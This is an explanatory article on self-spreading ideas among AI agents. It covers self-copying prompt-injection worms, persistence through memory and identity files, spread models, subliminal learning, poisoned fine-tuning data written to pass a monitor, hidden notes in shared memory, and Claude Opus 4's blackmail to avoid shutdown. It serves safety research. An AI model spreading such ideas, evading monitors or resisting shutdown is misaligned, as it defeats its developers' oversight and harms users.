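# Self-spreading ideas among AI agents: what limits them now and what would make them spread further

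## What it means for an idea to spread among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions on a computer and send messages. Agents increasingly hand each other subtasks, work in teams on the same code and post on a few social networks that people have set up for them. A text can therefore pass from one agent to another, and some texts lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. Researchers have studied this since early 2024, at first as a new kind of computer worm and later as something nearer to rumour or ideology. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiments that take the later approach. The group came mostly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its fellowship programme.

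### One assistant, two days

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix how a small web shop handles dates. The model writes a request to open a file, and the software around it opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then writes a change, requests a test run, reads the result and continues. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, including the programmer's request, the open files and its own earlier replies. Anthropic's guide to its assistant Claude Code explains that some of this text never appears on the programmer's screen. The context begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Text outside the context affects what the model does only if training has already worked it into the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

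When the programmer closes the assistant, the session ends and its context is lost. When the same model starts again on Tuesday, it has no information about the shop unless the software supplies it. At the start of every session, Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file of instructions that the user wrote and a memory file of notes that the assistant wrote for itself. If the assistant noted on Monday that the shop stores its dates in Greenwich time, that line is in the context when Tuesday's session opens, and the assistant will probably act on it. It would probably do the same if the line were wrong or had come from another agent's message. Anthropic warns users that Claude treats both files as context and not as enforced settings, so an instruction in a file only influences what the model writes next, as any other text in the context does.

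Some agents also have an identity file, an editable text that sets their persona and their limits. OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, calls this file SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software copies the file into the system prompt at the start of each new session, along with the memory file if there is one. In the default version, the agent reads that it wakes up fresh each session, that its files are its memory, and that it may revise this file as it learns who it is, provided it tells the user. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that edits to SOUL.md in the Hermes agent also take effect when the next session starts. A foreign idea that gets into such a file is therefore loaded in every new session as part of the agent's standing instructions, without the agent having to look for it.

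Memory files and identity files are two forms of long-term memory. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a May 2025 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines long-term memory as any mechanism for writing information that a model can read back across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the model is in use. This includes banks of notes, shared codebases and office chats, and might include regular retraining on recent work. Many running copies of a model, or instances, may draw on the same store, so a note by one can turn up in the context of all the others.

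### The drive and the content

Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if an agent that has adopted it changes its behaviour in ways that lead other agents to adopt it too, whether by active effort or as a side effect. A plainer name is "self-spreading idea". The comparison with disease is older than AI. As *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) summarises it, memetics treats ideas as passing from mind to mind much as viruses do. The Redwood essay's term "memetic spread" comes from memetics.

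A self-spreading idea has two parts. One is the drive to pass it on, and the other is the content, which is whatever else the idea leads its holder to believe or do. The content may be harmless. In one experiment it was a love of whales; in another it was the supremacy of AI systems over people. An idea can have one part with little or none of the other. A false note about a software library, left in a shared folder, has content but no drive, so it misleads whoever opens the folder but spreads no further. In some of the 2026 experiments, agents went on recruiting each other long after the original doctrine had thinned out.

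Papadopoulos and colleagues also divide ideas by type of content. Ideological content is a belief or an aim, such as the whale and supremacy examples. Action content is a concrete action, such as creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency or deleting files from a home directory. A researcher can check for an action by looking at the disk, but has to judge a belief from what the agent writes. For their teams of coding agents, the researchers had another model read each agent's final memory file and score it from 0 to 3. They counted an agent as an adopter only if it scored 3, meaning the file plainly advocated the ideology. Adoption in this sense refers to what an agent does and writes, so measuring it doesn't require settling whether a model believes anything.

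### The steps of spread

To keep spreading, an idea has to get through the following steps again and again.

1. It reaches an agent, through a message, a post or a file that both agents can open.
2. The agent adopts it. The agent may instead ignore the text, refuse it or warn others.
3. The agent stores it somewhere outside its context, usually in a file.
4. The stored text comes back into the context after the session has ended. A note that no later session opens does nothing, and in the 2026 experiments the choice of file made a large difference.
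5. The agent passes the idea on, and the next agent receives something recognisably the same. Agents restate things in their own words, and the resulting change over successive tellings is drift.
6. The idea escapes removal, whether by a user who reads the file, by monitoring software or by another agent that talks the holder out of it.

Each step can fail, and moderate losses at each one compound quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent holding the idea raises it in 80% of its encounters, and that the other agent adopts it 80% of the time, stores it 80% of the time, and finds it again next session 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, the transmission rate, meaning the share of encounters that produce a new agent able to pass the idea on, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The reproduction number is the average number of agents each holder passes the idea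 to, and it must be above one for the number of holders to grow. If each holder meets two other agents before losing the idea, the reproduction number is 0.82 and the idea dies out. If each meets three, it is 1.23 and the number of holders grows.

### Three ways of copying

The word "copy" covers quite different processes here, and defences against one may do nothing against another.

Sometimes the software around a model spreads a text. For example, an email assistant files every incoming message and later pastes old messages into the model's context when they seem relevant, so a text can enter the agent's store without the model having accepted it. The remedy is largely to change what the software stores, retrieves, and sends without asking.

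Papadopoulos and colleagues set out to study persuasion, in which one agent tells another about the idea in ordinary, readable messages and the other takes it up or declines. The model's own judgement can stop an idea from spreading this way, as can anything that sharpens that judgement, such as a warning in the system prompt. The researchers expect persuasion to matter more as agents gain autonomy and as developers close the easier technical routes.

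Influence can also pass between agents without either one noticing. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which an agent's leanings shifted those of its partners through conversation that looked harmless. Because such messages contain no explicit proposal, the receiving model has nothing to refuse, and a monitor that reads them may find nothing to flag.

Real cases can mix these. In the 2026 experiments, agents accepted some of the most durable ideas because of the arguments for them, then copied the text word for word, which kept drift low.

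### Self-copying prompts in 2024

Copying by software came first. It began with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model acts on them as if its user had given them. Three papers from 2024 examined the effects of instructions that also tell the model to reproduce them.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both pictures and text. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and sent it to the other with a question about it, and the other agent saved the picture in its own album. The researchers put a single doctored picture into one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents had the picture and were producing harmful questions and answers.

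Their mathematics applies to more than pictures. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier who asks the question infects its partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, for instance because newer pictures have pushed it out of a full album. Only half the agents ask in any round, so the share changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

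If β is greater than 2γ, the share of agents carrying the picture rises to 1 − 2γ/β and stays there. Otherwise it falls to zero, however many agents carried the picture at the start. A carrier infects up to β/2 partners per round and keeps the picture for 1/γ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is β/2γ, and the picture persists only if that number is above one. A larger population offers little protection, because the time needed to spread through it grows only with the logarithm of its size. If infection is certain and carriers never recover, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. A defence works if it lowers β or raises γ far enough, though Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical one. Their setting was about as favourable to spread as possible, because all the agents ran the same model, met at random, and saved every picture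 they received to their albums.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a worm aimed at a more everyday target, the email assistant. The worm, named Morris II after the one that spread across the early internet in 1988, has three parts: replication (the model's output repeats the text it received), propagation (the application carries that output to a new host) and payload (the harm done along the way). Replication and propagation together make up the drive, and the payload is the content. In one version, the worm's text sat in the assistant's store of old mail until a later message caused the software to retrieve it. In another, the model's output made the application forward the text immediately. The researchers tested the worm with Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, using their own virtual machines and mail.

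A later version of the work, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reported that each compromised assistant in a simulated mail system reached 20 new ones within one to three days, and reviewed guardrails that can stop the spread. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees and showed that such a worm is feasible, but nobody had observed one on public email.

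*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested teams of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents worked in a line, with a reader first and summarisers, editors and writers after it, and only the reader saw outside documents. The control was an injected text with the same harmful purpose but no instruction to copy itself. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the control text had trouble getting past the second agent, while the self-copying text went further. This is good evidence that an instruction to copy itself helps a text spread. But when all agents shared the full message history, the instruction hindered data theft in longer lines, probably because it added a step to an already complicated task. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better at recognising the attack, but once compromised it copied the text more accurately.

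Lee and Tiwari also built a simulated town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one carrier, the text reached every agent by turn 4.7 in a town of ten and by turn 6.3 in a town of twenty. It spread this way only when it also gained a high rating in the system that decides which memories an agent recalls. Without that rating, agents who got the text from a carrier failed to recall it later, and the number of carriers soon dropped to zero.

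Since then, attacks have been demonstrated on systems closer to the agents that people use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) demonstrates a worm that spreads between different agent programs without human action, through files that the programs keep between sessions. Defences have also improved. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of prompt injection, not all of them self-copying, on a system of six agents, and found that four design changes cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Engineers can reduce vulnerabilities of this kind, but persuasion is harder to prevent by design, because agents that never act on what other agents tell them are of little use in a team.

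### How large the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat "real but currently limited". Their ideas took effort to construct and often failed on models they had not been tuned for, and a short warning mostly stopped them from spreading. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* has a far more alarmed tone. It ranks spread during deployment, while a model is in use, as the most plausible near-term route to "consistent adversarial misalignment", in which a model works against its developers in ordinary situations as well as odd ones.

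The two positions are closer than they look. The essay also rates such spread as "still quite unlikely right now". The experiments used ideas that researchers engineered and tested mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither among the strongest models of late 2026. Redwood Research is concerned with an aim that arises unplanned in one instance and reaches others through shared files, code or infrastructure. Both sources predict that the danger will grow as agents become more capable and better connected. It is unclear which of today's limits will last. Developers are working to remove two of them, short memories and sparse contacts, because agents work better without them, but they have reason to keep models' readiness to refuse, if they can.

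## Memory: what survives when a session ends

An agent usually loses an idea when its session ends, even if nobody has noticed or objected to it. The idea survives only if the agent wrote it down and something loads that text into a later context.

Steady conversation can hide this weakness. Papadopoulos and colleagues first studied teams of six coding agents that could message each other throughout a run. If an agent drifted back to its work, another could remind it of the idea at any moment, and the agent seeded with the idea did much of the spreading itself. Just before the run ended, the software told the other agents that their contexts were about to disappear and gave them one turn to record what mattered. The researchers then built a harsher test, the virus chain, in which only files carry over from one session to the next.

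### How the virus chain works

Each agent in the chain has its own small computer and can reach other agents only through a messaging tool. It starts with an empty memory file and an identity file. The identity file normally contains OpenClaw's default text, which gives general guidance on acting independently and being careful with a user's data. The agent can rewrite both files, create others and run commands.

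To start a chain, the researchers replace one agent's identity file with only the idea. They pair this agent with several newcomers, each in a separate copy of the encounter. Both agents are started by an automatic message containing their partner's name and a request to continue their task or find one. Each agent then has ten turns, during which it can write to the other or ignore it. They often exchange four or more messages.

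A judge model then decides whether the newcomer has adopted the idea. The judge sees the conversation, but its verdict depends on the files the newcomer has changed. Those files must reflect the substance of the idea and contain instructions likely to make the agent pass it on when it next wakes. An agent that agrees for ten turns but saves nothing counts as a failure. For ideologies, the researchers also gave each adopter a turn to look through its files, then questioned it and scored from 0 to 2 how much of the original belief its answers expressed.

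Newcomers that did not adopt the idea leave the experiment. The adopters lose their context, keep their files and meet the next batch of newcomers, which the researchers divide evenly among them. With ten newcomers and two adopters, each adopter meets five; with five adopters, each meets two. This keeps the number of encounters the same at every hop, whereas a full simulation of a successful idea would soon become too large to run. The share of newcomers that adopt at a given hop estimates the transmission rate there. One weakness of the method is that when a hop produces only one or two adopters, all later results depend on them. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that their error bars treat the previous hop's outcome as fixed, so the true uncertainty at later hops is probably larger.

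The set-up helps an idea spread in some ways. The agents mostly start with nothing to do and a partner who is ready to talk, and ten turns of undivided attention may be more than agents get from each other in ordinary use. But an agent holding the idea has only those ten turns to pass it on, and cannot try again the next day.

### Identity file or ordinary file

The clearest result about memory comes from the ideas that call for a concrete action, which the researchers had tuned on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their adoption dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. Adopters could choose where to save the idea, and 88% put it in the identity file, while the rest put it in another file. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared how the two groups did in their next encounters and recorded which side was responsible for each failure.

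| Where the holder kept the idea | Newcomer adopted it | Failed because of the holder | Failed because of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, with nothing else in it (first agent) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file (88% of adopters) | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file (12% of adopters) | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between the 55% and 17% success rates comes from how often holders argued for the idea. Holders with the idea in their identity file argued for it in 77% of encounters, compared with about a third for holders with it in an ordinary file. When holders did argue for it, newcomers adopted the idea 71% of the time in the first group and about 55% in the second. If the second group had argued for it as often as the first, its success rate would have been about 42%.

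This happens because an agent with the idea in a side file starts each session as a default assistant, and has to open the file and then treat an old note as something to act on today. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that such agents often missed the instructions or dismissed them, and never tried to spread anything. The 68% therefore probably includes some agents that read the note and dismissed it, but "forgetting" describes the result better than "refusal".

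An agent can have an idea in its identity file and still fail to raise it, as the first row of the table suggests. The first agent almost always raised the idea, because its identity file contained nothing else. Later holders usually combined the idea with OpenClaw's default text, and nearly a quarter of their encounters failed because of the holder. In a variant where the agents had coding tasks, holders most often failed because project files from their last session distracted them.

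The agents chose the file themselves, which weakens the comparison. An agent with doubts may have been more likely to use a side file. The researchers wiped its context afterwards, so its doubts could affect the next session only through what it had written, but an unenthusiastic or incomplete note would be enough to lower the figure. A cleaner test would place identical text in the two locations by hand. Also, 17% is not an upper limit for ordinary files. Haiku agents were reluctant to rewrite their identity files for an ideology, so the ideologies that lasted among them spread through extra files that each agent created and shared word for word. Gemini 3 Flash agents often agreed to overwrite the identity file completely.

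Ideas that had spread well in the talkative coding teams spread poorly with the wipes. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved six of them into the virus chain unchanged, AI supremacy and German dominance didn't spread even to the first newcomer, and the love of whales had trouble spreading beyond a few hops. The other three lasted ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the original belief, and progressively less along the chain. The default identity file probably explains some of the early failures, since the coding agents had nothing like it. Even so, an ideology lasted with its content mostly intact only after the researchers developed new versions by selecting for survival in files.

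### How memory returns in working agents

Working agents have more kinds of memory than the chain's two files. For a self-spreading idea, the important difference between these kinds is how the stored text gets back into the agent's context.

Some text from earlier work returns to the model automatically. When a long session fills the context, many agent programs have the model write a summary and continue from it, so an idea survives if the model includes it in its summary of the work. Agent programs also load memory files and identity files at the start of every session. Chat assistants that remember a user across conversations use notes that the software adds to later chats. An idea in such notes has a good chance of affecting what the model writes, but it stays with one user unless another channel carries it to others.

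Other memory enters a session only when the agent or its software looks it up. The agent may open a folder of notes, or the software may search a large store for text that resembles the current conversation. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, the self-copying text depended on a retrieval system of this kind.

Ideas can also persist in shared work, such as a codebase. An agent rarely has a reason to reread its old notes, but it has to open the code it is about to change. Any comment in that file then enters its context, and later the context of the next agent to work on the file. A foreign idea in a much-edited file may therefore reach more agents than one in a notes folder, though only those working on that part of the project.

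### The AI Village: inheriting a summary

The AI Village has run agents with such memory for more than a year. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started it with four agents running two hours a day. It now has 27 agents from several developers, running eight hours a day with a group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich reports on it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The report is closer to fieldwork than to an experiment, so it can't be used to estimate rates, but it covers a much longer period than ten turns.

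At the start of a session, the software gives each agent a prompt with its name, its tools, the current goal, recent chat and its memory file. After 40 actions, the agent must decide what to add to the file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it and continues with the shorter version. Each agent therefore works from a summary of its past, and eventually from a summary of earlier summaries.

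Doubt is one of the first things lost from an agent's memory. An agent may finish a task half sure of the result and write that it has checked the document. Within the same session, it can still go back to its action log and find the mistake. Kozobarich observes that after several rounds of condensing, only the conclusion is left, and the agent takes it as given in the next session. In one case, an agent called Claude Code had a technical fault during a game about hidden saboteurs, and the other agents voted it out. A human organiser explained the fault the next day. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them later recorded in its memory, despite the explanation, that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

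In another episode, agents came close to creating a self-spreading idea without anyone designing it. They had built a web tool for checking eligibility for benefits and were offering it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents took the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future outreach should mention it. They exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The memory entry had the content of a self-spreading idea, here a false belief, and the drive, an instruction to repeat it, although the audience was mostly human.

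Most of what the Village agents write down gets little use afterwards. They write onboarding guides but don't point new agents to them, and they document lessons but then have to learn them again. They can now search the Village's whole history, but they still make little use of it in their practical work. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written artefacts made knowledge more stable only if later agents read and reworked them. Similarly, in the virus chain, an idea in a side file usually went unused.

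This neglect protects agents from foreign ideas but also wastes useful knowledge, so developers are trying to end it. According to Kozobarich, major AI companies have begun to build memory reviews that run between sessions. Such a review could remove a foreign idea, but it could also rewrite a tentative note as a firm one or move a forgotten note to where every session will load it.

### Stores that would carry ideas further

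Letting agents edit their own identity files is the simplest way to loosen the limit, and OpenClaw already does this by default. Papadopoulos and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, since many real systems do not let an agent change its own system prompt. The table allows a rough estimate of the effect. With 88% of holders using the identity file, the average success rate was about 50%, so a holder needed about two encounters to replace itself. If all holders had done only as well as those with ordinary files, each would have needed about six. A developer can slow the spread somewhat by making the identity file read-only, but the assistant will then adapt less to its user.

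Shared stores would change the process more deeply. In the virus chain, every agent has its own files, so an idea has to spread to new agents one at a time. An entry in a shared store could reach thousands of instances without any conversation. Redwood Research's essay gives the example of a model that, in a few contexts, objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. This usually has no important effect, but occasionally an instance writes a prominent note about it in the shared memory, where people cannot easily read it, to make later instances care more. As later instances read the note, an attitude that was rare when training ended becomes common during use.

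Tests before release are poorly suited to catching this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 writes such a note. A test of 1,000 sessions would probably find none, while a developer running a million sessions a day would collect about a hundred. A larger test would only partly help. Redwood Research points out that even a developer who can build an artificial memory bank of realistic size may be unable to reproduce the long history behind a real one, in which each generation of instances decides what to keep.

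The example assumes a store that people cannot read. Today's notes are mostly text, which a user can open and read. A future memory might hold vectors, long lists of numbers that record a model's internal activity and that the model could recall directly. Vectors would probably preserve more than a summary does, but a person would learn nothing by looking at them. Redwood Research recommends keeping memory in text, though it thinks this may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that text is only a partial safeguard, because a model may be able to hide messages in ordinary-looking sentences.

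The essay, published in May 2025, described the whole danger as speculative, with no clear example and no clear idea of which medium would carry the values. The virus chain has since become an engineered example in plain text files, but the case for vectors still rests on argument.

Instead of keeping a separate store, a developer might also use online training, retraining the model every few days on recent code, conversations and events so that it knows them without having them in its context. Whether this works as a memory depends on the training method. If people rate the model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like, an instance has no easy way to send a particular message to its successors, because the raters decide what gets reinforced. Redwood Research thinks an instance could use this channel only if it were already manipulating its own training, and perhaps coordinating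 with other instances. But if the developer trains the model to reproduce recent documents, whatever agents wrote in them can pass into the weights. Every later session would then start with it, and deleting the original documents would not remove it.

### Training data and later models

Even without online training, text that agents produce can end up in the training data of the next model. This route takes months rather than the seconds a message takes, and developers filter the training data. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test this route, but in one of their transcripts a Gemini 3 Flash agent discussing the welfare of AI systems told another agent that their ideas would remain in the training data of future models.

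The best-documented case so far is a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several generations of the company's models. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, the reward signal used to train that personality tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned the creatures. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. Some of those outputs went back into the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though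 it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool. No goal drove the habit, and it began with a reward rather than persuasion by any agent. Still, the case establishes that a quirk can pass from one commercial model to the next through reused outputs, and that a developer can take months to find out why, even when the quirk is as easy to search for as the word "goblin".

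Published text can also influence how later models act. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down, and it resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* that Anthropic later said it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. Anthropic also said that new training had eliminated the behaviour. If Anthropic is right about the source, a widespread story about AI systems influenced how one of them acted. Agents now write some of the text that later models will learn from.

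Repeated training does not necessarily make a trait stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small open models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. In each of many rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's outputs. The trait mostly faded or held steady. With enough data, a mystical, effusive tone lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Where traits did grow in these settings, the writing usually became incoherent; in one run, the model with superstitious optimism ended up repeating lucky emojis.

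The exception matters for online training. Roe and colleagues also trained a model to favour one of two answers. The favoured answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, to imitate users who consistently prefer newer replies. Traits such as superstitious optimism could grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. So the kind of training that Redwood Research considers a poor channel for messages can still strengthen a disposition, provided that raters keep preferring it and the weights carry over. Restarting from a clean model protects strongly against this, but frequently retraining a deployed model would remove that protection.

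### Traits in data that looks clean

Unlike the cases so far, subliminal learning passes on a trait that a reader could not find in the data, even in principle. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

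Nief and colleagues argue that this is a fragile side effect of a cheap training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights *W*₀ and learns a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both preferences weakened at lower and higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student was trained at rank 32 under Qwen's default system prompt. It named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with one that called it ChatGPT.

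That makes accidental spread by this route less likely, but the question remains open. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. Other researchers who also see the effect only in low-rank training regard the low rank as part of the mechanism, not as evidence of an artefact. The effect usually requires that teacher and student start from the same model or ones that behave very similarly. This seriously limits spread between companies, but less so within a company that trains its models on each other's outputs.

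A trait can also last through more than one round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that favoured owls. They had it produce lists of numbers, fine-tuned a fresh copy on those lists, and repeated this for ten generations. Only the first model's training data mentioned owls. That model named owls in every answer to the test questions, the next generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never did in 300 answers. Most of the loss came at the first step and the decline then slowed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preference would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

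When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so an ordinary test would have missed the trait. But the models' internal activity still showed the shift on every test question. When the researchers added that shift to the untreated model, it named owls in about 19% of answers, even with no system prompt. A developer who checks only behaviour, and in the wrong setting, could therefore conclude that a model lacks the trait when it still carries it.

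Vo and colleagues used LoRA, and chose two of their three chains because the starting models produced plenty of usable number lists. Among eight starting models that differed only in their random seed, between 1.5% and 96.5% of outputs passed the filter. In a chain that started from a model with a very low pass rate, the trait died out at once. The trait was only a liking for owls, although Cloud and colleagues had shown that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same hidden way. None of these experiments passed on a drive to spread an idea, which would have to survive the same losses and then affect what the new model does among other agents.

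Screening can fail on readable data as well. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor and did not face the other defences used in real training. The result still implies that a model trying to influence its successors would have a possible method.

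In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all of which came with a distinctive prompt. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that cheating made up only a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 16% with the distinctive prompt and did not change without it. They explain that the contrast with the clean examples teaches the model to connect the bad behaviour with the prompt instead of with the task in general. A better monitor might not solve this problem, because a developer who tests each batch of data separately could approve both batches and still train a model that misbehaves when it sees the distinctive prompt.

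## Contacts: how many an idea needs, and how teams of agents are laid out

An idea that survives in an agent's files spreads further only if that agent goes on to meet others that do not hold it yet. Call these fresh contacts, and let *k* be the average number that a holder meets before it loses the idea. If *p* is the transmission rate, the reproduction number is

*R* = *k* × *p*.

Since *R* must be above one for the number of holders to grow, *k* must be greater than 1/*p*. Papadopoulos and colleagues use this rule to interpret their virus chain. If half the agents an idea reaches adopt it, each holder needs more than two fresh contacts; if one in a hundred adopts it, each holder needs more than a hundred. An agent posting on a busy forum might have that many, but an agent with only five colleagues won't.

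The number of contacts depends partly on time. If a holder meets *m* new agents per session and keeps the idea for *s* sessions, then *k* = *m* × *s* and *R* = *p* × *m* × *s*. Halving the time an idea stays in an agent's files therefore reduces *R* as much as halving the number of agents the holder meets per session or its chance of persuading each one. Suppose an agent meets one new agent per session and persuades half of those it meets. If its owner restores its files to a clean copy after every session, *R* is 0.5 and the idea dies out. If the owner does this once every four sessions, *R* is 2. Restoring files on a schedule doesn't require the owner to recognise a foreign idea, but it also erases the agent's useful notes.

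### Running out of newcomers

The rule *R* = *k* × *p* describes the early stage, when nearly every agent a holder meets is new to the idea. Later, holders meet each other more often. Gu and colleagues derived an equation for the spread of their doctored picture that covers both stages.

If a share *c* of all agents carries the picture, the chance that a given pair has a carrier asking and a non-carrier answering is *c*(1 − *c*), and the picture then passes on with probability β. Since there are half as many pairs as agents, new carriers add β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 to the share, while losses take away γ*c*. The share in the next round is therefore

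*c*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)*c*ₜ + β*c*ₜ(1 − *c*ₜ)/2.

In continuous time, this becomes the differential equation given earlier. The factor 1 − *c* is the share of partners who don't currently carry the picture. When half of the agents carry it, half of a carrier's chances to pass it on fall on agents that already have it. Growth stops when each carrier passes the picture to an average of one other agent before losing it. At that point the share of carriers is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is β/2γ. This share is one third when *R* is 1.5 and three quarters when *R* is 4. Individual agents keep losing the picture and catching it again, because recovered agents are not immune in the model.

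Two other results from the paper apply beyond pictures. Gu and colleagues distinguish carrying the picture from acting on it. A carrier misbehaves in a given round with probability α, so the share of agents that visibly misbehave is only α*c*, and an operator who counts them will underestimate how far the picture has spread. The paper also gives the time needed to reach a chosen share of the population from a single carrier, which grows as

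2/(β − 2γ) × ln *N*,

where *N* is the number of agents. The fraction in front matters more than the population. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, a population a thousand times larger takes about 138 more rounds, compared with 14 when infection is certain and permanent, and the picture levels off at a fifth of the agents. A defence that fails to push *R* below one may still buy people a good deal of time.

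### Ten hops with two, three or six contacts

The virus chain supplies a value for *p*. The success rates for identity files and ordinary files, weighted by how many adopters used each, give

*p* = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

We can't estimate *k* from the chain, because the researchers chose how many newcomers each holder met, so the table shows results for several values. The calculations start with one holder and assume that encounters are independent and that the supply of newcomers never runs out. The chance of dying out comes from the standard theory of branching processes.

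| Fresh contacts per holder | Expected holders in the tenth generation, *p* = 0.50 | Chance that the idea eventually dies out | Expected holders in the tenth generation, ordinary files only (*p* = 0.17) | Chance that the idea eventually dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 97% | 0.00002 | 100% |
| 3 | 63 | 23% | 0.001 | 100% |
| 6 | about 64,000 | 2% | 1.2 | 95% |

With three contacts, one holder leads on average to 63 holders in the tenth generation and about 180 over all ten. If agents could use only ordinary files, the same three contacts would leave almost none by the tenth generation. The difference between two contacts and three is just as large. Two contacts keep the idea going on average, but an idea with an *R* barely above one usually dies out by chance while it has few holders. Even with three contacts, nearly a quarter of ideas that start with one agent die out, about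 half of them at the first hop. An idea that starts with twenty agents is unlikely to die out by chance, so the same idea can look harmless in a small test and still spread after a larger release.

These rates are probably higher than a typical idea would reach in a real network. An automated search produced many variants of each message and kept those that spread best, so the 50% rate applies to those variants and not to a typical idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran that search on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table's value of *p* would be zero for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would not pass these ideas on even when its identity file told it to. Most of the agents were also idle, and every partner was a newcomer, whereas in a real network a holder would keep meeting agents that it had already converted or that had already rejected the idea.

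The assumption of independent encounters is probably wrong too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents tend to make the same choice when they share a model, similar software and a similar context. If one such agent rejects an idea, the others probably will as well. An average of 50% could then come from a mixture of networks where nearly every agent accepts the idea and networks where almost none do. That makes the average a poor guide to any one network and the worst case worse than the table shows.

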